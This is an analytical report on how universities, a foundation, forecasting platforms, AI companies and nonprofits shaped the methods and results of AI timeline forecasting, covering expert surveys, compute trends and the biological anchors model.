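# How institutions shaped the methods of AI forecasting

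## What AI forecasts predict and how an institution can affect them

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, and what will happen afterwards. Most of the work is about when advanced AI will arrive and how fast AI will keep improving once it is roughly as able as people. Forecasters call an estimate of the arrival date a "timeline", and usually give it as a probability distribution over dates. They call the later period of improvement "takeoff", and use "takeoff speed" to mean how long it lasts. A forecaster's timeline does not determine their view of takeoff speed, so someone can expect human-level AI within five years and slow improvement after that, or a long wait followed by a few months of very rapid change.

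Universities, a philanthropic foundation, forecasting platforms, AI companies and small nonprofits have all produced AI forecasts, and each has tended to favour its own method. It is hard to judge whether the institution shaped the method, and whether the method shaped the forecast, without knowing exactly what the forecasters were predicting.

### Milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, uses a definition of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional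 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Expert surveys more often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has varied. An early definition, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, required machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required them to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore refer to machines with rather different abilities.

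The term transformative AI comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which a system passes if it does everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, if it does the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or wages at a similar cost, or if it is itself the technology that drives the transition, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI or HLMI, so a system that sped up science enormously but could do little else would count.

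The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast of the 1,714 who gave dates for HLMI reached 50% in 2047. For the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast of the 774 who answered reached 50% in 2116. That is 69 years later, although the two events look nearly the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the group's 2016 survey, found a similar gap, with a wait of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation.

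No one has established what causes the gap, but differences between the questions may contribute. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the researchers who dated full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for full automation to the need for firms to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so this explanation holds only if many of them disregarded the instruction, which Grace and colleagues consider possible.

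Sarma and colleagues still draw a useful distinction between three stages: capability, when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; deployment, when people use it widely in products and workplaces; and social transformation, when it measurably changes productivity, employment or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps can also be short, at least between the first two stages. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The term "takeoff" is ambiguous in the same way, because some writers measure it by AI systems' abilities and others by economic growth.

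### Medians and compute

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and one who gives it a 40% chance by 2030 can both have a median of 2045, but the second has far more reason to prepare now.

A median forecast can also be conditional on the event happening. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting panels, asked its panel members whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median year of 2050 and a 75% chance of it happening by 2065. For superforecasters, who are selected for unusually accurate records on short-term questions, the corresponding median year was 2047. An expert who held exactly the median expert views would put the overall chance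 of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That expert's unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s.

Many forecasts are based on amounts of computation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second continuously, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a hundred days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years of growth at that rate would take training compute from Grok 4's level to 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

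Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that compute falls by a factor of ten each year, a result that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>24</sup> next year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a factor of ten a year as its best guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word.

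Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If next year's model used five times the operations and methods ten times as efficient, it would have 50 times the effective compute of this year's. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the efficiency gain, the multiple would be 10 or 250. Nearly all of that spread comes from the efficiency estimate, since Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of between four and six a year. An analyst's judgement, and anything that influences it, can therefore change the efficiency estimate much more than the compute estimate.

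The multiplication also simplifies by assuming that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

### The settings and five questions to ask of them

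University researchers, often with nonprofits, have surveyed AI experts. Open Philanthropy used biological anchors, quantities such as the computation done by a human brain, to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. Writers on blogs and online forums argued about takeoff, and economists and foundation staff later turned parts of the argument into growth models. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from many people and score them once the answer is known. AI companies fit scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, and their leaders make public predictions. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measure and extrapolate trends. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios for the public, and RAND advises governments.

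None of these groups started with an agreed way of working. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) consulted 15 experts from academia, government, industry and nonprofits. They found no published consensus on where the field should go, and the experts recommended a wide variety of methods. This left a good deal of room for each group's circumstances to influence its choice of methods.

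To identify those circumstances, it helps to ask who pays for the forecast, what decision it is meant to inform, who reviews it before publication, who reads it, and what consequences the forecaster faces if it is wrong.

The institution that pays for a forecast and the decision it faces can determine the form of the forecast. Open Philanthropy paid for Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and was also its main user, since it was deciding whether to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. It could decide this without a date, so Karnofsky gave minimum probabilities: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, with moderate confidence, and at least 1%, with high confidence. Without that view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. Forecasting platforms, by contrast, must publish resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle a question.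 Sarma and colleagues argue that this requirement narrows what the platforms forecast and probably makes their dates earlier.

Some AI forecasts go through years of review before publication, and others go through none. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in late 2023 and released a preprint in January 2024, but a journal didn't publish the paper until October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress appeared in a newsletter for informal opinions, under a notice that the opinions were the authors' own, and the writer said the number might change from day to day. Journals check forecasts more thoroughly, but newsletters can publish more current numbers, which matters in a field that moves this fast.

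Some forecasters, unlike a university survey team, must consider what their work will reveal to rivals. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

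The consequences of being wrong are the hardest of the five to determine. People on forecasting platforms lose points or money when they are wrong, while a survey respondent's answer is only one among thousands. Company leaders risk their reputations, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms with the boldest timelines are often those investing the most, so the prediction and the spending support each other. Short-term scores do not yet favour earlier or later timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later.

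### Why influence is hard to establish

In 2020, Open Philanthropy's biological anchors report put its median forecast for transformative AI around 2050. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one or two years. These forecasts concern different milestones, and new models came out in the roughly five and a half years between them, so the contrast can't simply be credited to the difference between a foundation and a company.

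The people in these settings also overlap. Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, including Amodei, were close friends. Open Philanthropy had by then also funded Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting tournaments informs the platforms. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can produce correlated errors, in which case agreement between two settings is weaker evidence than it looks.

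Selection may also explain why forecasts differ between groups. People choose where they work and which surveys they answer, and they may already hold their views when they do. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh asked three groups the same HLMI question and got medians of 2065 from robotics experts, 2061 from AI experts and 2039 from non-experts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from volunteers who answered the project's 2025 survey, though for a version of HLMI limited to cognitive tasks. Neither result shows that belonging to a group changed its members' forecasts.

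METR may have influenced how its own staff judge AI. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI raised the value of their work, its staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had its past research in mind, including a 2025 study in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. This explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that sceptical people join METR, or that AI helps less with the work done there.

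### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence could show that an institution's effect on a forecast is more than plausible. One is a documented procedure that changed the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The median predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years in the first format and 17 in the second. Because they assigned the formats at random, the format must have caused most or all of the difference. Linking such an effect to an institution would also require a record showing that its rules, reviewers or funders led it to choose the procedure.

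Another sign of an institution's influence would be a different result from the same data in a different setting. Estimates of algorithmic progress might provide such evidence, but they rarely differ only in their setting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, compares figures from Epoch AI, Amodei, and a paper by Gundlach and colleagues. It finds that they nearly agree, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving every 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimates progress at 16 to 60 times a year, against a standard estimate of about 3. MIRI's estimate covers later models and includes the training that follows pretraining, so differences in data and definition could explain the gap without any institutional influence.

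Outsiders could seldom make this comparison for company forecasts because the data were private. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI developers rarely share figures like OpenAI's loss record, and released Anthropic's own in response. By then, analysts at METR had fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

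Even when two institutions use the same data, a difference between their forecasts has to be large relative to the differences within each institution to show an institutional effect. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between individual experts made up about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. Comparing one analyst from each institution would therefore prove very little about the institutions' influence.

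The remaining kind of evidence comes from forecasters who change their method after moving to another institution. Comparing the same person's work before and after a move avoids much of the selection problem. Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model at Open Philanthropy and now analyses measured trends at METR. Her move may not explain the change, because the OpenAI loss record did not exist in 2020 and she might have turned to such data wherever she worked.

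## Universities and the expert survey, 1972 to 2026

### Individual predictions

Many early forecasts of human-level AI were one person's opinion. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his test of machine intelligence about 30% of the time, and computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have offered dates ever since. Surveys collect many opinions instead, and Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, carried out an early one in 1972. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of his respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

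The case against relying on individual predictions came from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI, a small nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two Singularity Institute researchers had compiled from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

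Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and that year if they gave one with a 50% probability. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median estimate, so a survey of dozens of people counted as one prediction. Some forecasters gave dates only for partial AI or for superintelligence. Armstrong used those dates unadjusted because the database held about as many of each.

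The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but there was a cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had expected this from research on expert judgement, since experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people who predict the arrival of AI get almost no feedback.

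They considered two popular explanations for the dates. The first was that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second was that a date about 20 years off lets researchers take credit for relevant work without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. The cluster of dates about 20 years off fits this explanation, which is based on the penalties for error in a research career, but it fits others too.

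The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, which included the option "expert authority". That label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

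Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Even so, people who had chosen to work on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, so a survey's result could depend heavily on which researchers it reached. The recount does not settle whether incentives affected the forecasts. People with the least professional stake in AI rarely chose a date 10 to 25 years away, but those who already expected AI soon may have been more likely to become AGI researchers or futurists.

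### How a survey produces a date

Katja Grace, who found the error, leads AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley, California. Its surveys of AI researchers are the longest-running of their kind and follow a four-step method.

The organisers first choose whom to survey. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Using a list of authors spares organisers from having to decide who counts as an expert, but it leaves out AI researchers who do not publish their work, including some at AI companies.

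Each respondent then gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The fixed-probabilities format sets the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years format usually sets the dates at 10, 20 and 50 years from now.

Next, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, whose density at *t* years from now is proportional to *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*/*θ*</sup>, where *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis and *k* sets its shape. For someone who answers 3, 20 and 66 years in the fixed-probabilities format, *k* is 1 and *θ* is about 29 years.

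Finally, the analysts average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose a second respondent answers 12, 80 and 266 years. After 37 years the first person's curve is at 72% and the second's is at 28%, which average to 50%, so the combined median is 37 years away. The average of their individual medians is 50 years. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but a minority with very short timelines could have produced that figure, so the typical respondent may not have shared that view.

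The curve assumes that the milestone will eventually come, because a gamma distribution always approaches 100%. It therefore does not naturally fit the views of someone who thinks the milestone may never come. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced the answer "never" with the largest number that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Tom Adamczewski. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2024), it came with open-source code, so anyone can test other choices.

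Expert surveys collect quick judgements, however careful the statistics. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opened by telling respondents that the questionnaire should take about 15 minutes and asking for their "current best guesses".

### The surveys since 2012

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. Some people feared that machines more intelligent than humans might arrive within decades, while others regarded this as science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

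They had approached four groups: the 100 most cited AI authors, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and participants in two AGI events. Toby Walsh criticised the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, while 72 came from the AGI group, which was the most willing to answer and gave the earliest dates. Armstrong's recount makes this criticism serious.

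Later organisers mostly avoided this problem by contacting researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and four co-authors did this in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues did it in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys. AI Impacts returned to the two conferences in 2022, contacting a random half of their authors, and added four more venues in 2023.

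| Year of survey | Responses (rate) | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2012–13 and 2019 surveys defined HLMI differently from the other three. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and this group's combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The group's forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier.

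The forecast wait for HLMI has shortened from survey to survey, whereas individual predictions seemed to stay a fixed number of years away. It was 45 years in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of the drop came in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI Impacts also asked about takeoff. In 2023, respondents assessed an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median probability of a dramatic acceleration was only 20% within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. Four of these five medians were the same as in 2016, so researchers' views on takeoff hardly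 changed while their timelines shortened.

The most recent wave dates from 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results under a title that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". In late November 2026 the project listed no survey from 2025 or 2026. The date of 2047 therefore records opinion in October 2023, and the newest answers in the series are about two years old. Other groups have continued to survey AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel repeatedly, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, a policy view that implies no particular date.

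### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 medians for HLMI and the full automation of labour are 69 years apart, a gap that is hard to defend as a considered opinion. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to take over every occupation then or soon after. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three of their surveys. The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. The combined forecasts from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

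A third estimate was indirect. Respondents stated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 when Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI directly and 93 when they asked about full automation.

The choice of question even affects whether researchers' forecasts seem to be moving earlier or later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later. From 2022 to 2023 both moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years respectively, and this agreement makes the shift much more convincing than either date. AI Impacts fairly summarised it as a fall of one to five decades in the expected time to human-level performance.

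People who use the surveys don't always notice how similar the two questions are. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as a framing effect, but they use Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI. Under that definition, a long wait between HLMI and full automation would be reasonable. The 2023 respondents were estimating when a much more demanding milestone would be reached.

The published estimate of 24 years until HLMI also combines the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities format with the 34 from the fixed-years format. The first format alone would have given a headline date of about 2040, and the second about 2057. Grace and colleagues used both because psychologists, beginning with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, had shown that wording affects judgement. This is unusually direct evidence that a research tradition shaped the survey's procedure and thereby changed the forecast date,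 although any organisation could have borrowed the same idea from psychology.

### What academic practice changed

AI Impacts' surveys resemble academic work, although AI Impacts is not a university department. Researchers at the universities of Bonn and Oxford were among the nine people who wrote the report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The ethics committee at Bonn approved the project, and the team registered its plan for the 2023 survey and analysis in advance and published the anonymised data and full questionnaire. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the report, as it had the 2016 survey. Nothing suggests that the ethics committee changed any questions. Open data have been more clearly useful, because they allowed Adamczewski's reanalysis and, earlier, Grace's correction of Armstrong and Sotala.

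Fixed wording was probably the most valuable of these practices. AI Impacts repeated most of the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, so it could attribute the fall from 2060 to 2047 to a change in opinion. For consistency, it even kept a mistake from an earlier survey, in which the last interval in the fixed-years question on HLMI is 40 years rather than the 50 used in the other questions. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, changed many questions in 2019, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the other surveys, according to the summary of the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The drawback of fixed wording is that organisers must keep questions they might no longer choose to ask.

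Peer review had little visible effect on the results. The preprint by Grace and colleagues and the journal version, published 21 months later, give the same dates for HLMI. Opinion elsewhere shifted considerably in that time. According to the journal version, the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Readers who waited for the reviewed paper received a forecast that was two years out of date.

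Delays also occur outside peer review. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) submitted *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* to a journal in March 2013. The journal accepted it within a month, then took a year to put it online. AI Impacts has also been slow when no journal was involved. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on survey methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". There, Grace defended releasing results before review, arguing that publication is costly and slow and that findings are more interesting when they are new.

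The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, and it let the team pay respondents. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, the team offered $50 to one group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Grace puts the cost of such payments at about $100,000. Without a generous funder, the survey would probably have had fewer respondents, and perhaps less typical ones.

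Grace responds to the suspicion that the surveys might favour their funders' views by saying that funding for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend so much on reducing bias only to introduce it deliberately. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of distorting results, but it does not address the choice of topics. Funders concerned about catastrophic risk may be more willing to pay for surveys that ask about it, and the 2023 questionnaire had new questions on a range of risks. No published record shows that a funder requested them.

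The team also consulted people from several of the other settings. In the acknowledgements, it thanked Ajeya Cotra, who built Open Philanthropy's biological anchors model; Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project. It did not specify what help each person gave. Even so, the surveys and those organisations' forecasts are not wholly separate sources of evidence.

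Publishing the surveys as academic papers seems to have helped them reach a wide audience. According to Grace, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. TIME's profile *Katja Grace* credited her with giving the public some sense of how AI researchers see the future.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have mostly objected that the respondents are unrepresentative, that too few people respond, and that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Others suspect that people worried about AI risk are more likely to take part.

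AI Impacts answers that it wrote individually to every author it could find and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 Grace also varied the names and logos on the invitations, using combinations that included Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and sent some invitations with none. Every combination got a response rate of 8 or 9% before reminders, so the names made no clear difference to how many people answered. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but it is a rare attempt to measure how an institution's name affects a forecast.

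The sample was not fully representative. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of it. The second difference affects the forecast date, because researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in all three surveys. If the Asia-educated group had responded at the overall rate, the forecast would have been somewhat earlier.

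Much of the defence concerns extinction risk, which drew the fiercest criticism. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the figure was the same among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from people already worried about AI, but it does not directly test the date for HLMI. The most relevant figure for dates is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Enthusiasts for the subject therefore can't have dominated the sample, but most of the researchers were estimating something they had given limited thought.

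The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with roughly 4,250 respondents, had a response rate of 4%. A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. If the 15% who answered gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the other 85% would have given it 40%, the average for everyone would be 41.5%. Grace can rule out much bias from people who gave up partway, because 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She can't do the same for people who never opened the questionnaire, and she accepts that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate.

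The objection about forecasting skill is the hardest to answer, and the organisers now largely concede it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?* complained that the paper on the 2016 survey listed reasons to trust AI experts' foresight, but that none of its key findings raised the possibility that they were poor forecasters. Grace and colleagues are much more guarded in the later paper. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the wide disagreement between them limits how many can be close to the truth. The raw data give another reason for caution. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is logically impossible because the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't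 fall as the date gets later.

Grace's remaining defence is that policymakers already rely on some view of the future, usually unstated, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Averages can also be fairly accurate when the individual answers are not. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, not those that respondents share, such as a tendency to give later dates for occupations than for tasks. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates and doing more dedicated analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

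## Open Philanthropy and the biological anchors model, 2015 to 2020

### Why a grantmaker wanted a date

Open Philanthropy had to act on some view of AI timelines, and its staff did the kind of dedicated analysis that Grace recommends. The foundation funds causes as different as farm animal welfare, global health and biosecurity, so money it spends on AI risk is not available for the others. Open Philanthropy lists a brief investigation from 2015 as its first look at AI risk. Karnofsky's 2016 statement superseded that investigation. His estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 helped make AI a higher priority, but he supported it with arguments rather than a model that others could inspect and adjust.

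Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the biological anchors model. She told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the most important question for the foundation was whether there was a good case for putting the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years in the tens of percent. If there was, the foundation would put more money into AI risk. It could also fund more specific projects, because it would have a fair idea of which organisations would build transformative AI and what kind of model they would use. And it would find it easier to persuade other people to work on the problem.

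Cotra expected that the foundation's plans would have changed more if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years. The foundation would then have favoured projects that take longer to produce results, such as working with high-school students, influencing political parties and teaching reasoning broadly. It would have had more reason to talk to people whose children might become AI researchers than to current machine-learning researchers.

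For these choices, the chance of an early arrival mattered more than the median, and there is direct evidence that the funder's priorities influenced what went into Cotra's model. A very large training run might take years to finish even after someone could pay for it, which would push the latest dates in her forecast later still. She told Filan that she hadn't studied this delay in depth, partly because the foundation was mostly interested in the chance that transformative AI would come soon. However, Cotra had more confidence in her median than in the early dates.

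The foundation was already betting on a substantial chance of advanced AI arriving early before Cotra finished, so her result supported its existing policy. That is a reason to look closely at how much of the model depended on her judgement. It doesn't show that the result was biased, and she could describe in some detail what the foundation would have done with the opposite answer.

### Earlier brain estimates and the foundation's reports

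For decades, researchers had used the brain to forecast AI. In a 1998 article, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina's image processing. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

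The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this by about 2020.

Both men predicted when computers would be as fast as a brain, but such a computer would also need suitable software. Cotra told Filan that forecasts in this tradition usually put AGI between 2010 and 2030, which she considered too early because they underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program. Her main addition was an estimate of how much computation that search would take.

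Ajeya Cotra first needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Open Philanthropy considered this important enough to assign to another researcher, Joe Carlsmith. His 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods. He counted the operations needed to imitate the brain's known mechanisms, and scaled up from computer systems that match a small part of the brain, as Moravec had done. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and estimated how much information its parts exchange. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

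The simplest argument for that number multiplies three estimates. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and imitating each firing might take between one and ten operations. Critics usually object that the brain is too impressive and too poorly understood for such a small figure, and that neurons may do a lot of computation internally. But the brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so the work inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as many operations as the work of one synapse before it dominated the total. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. Cotra accepted his conclusion, while allowing for an error of a couple of factors of ten.

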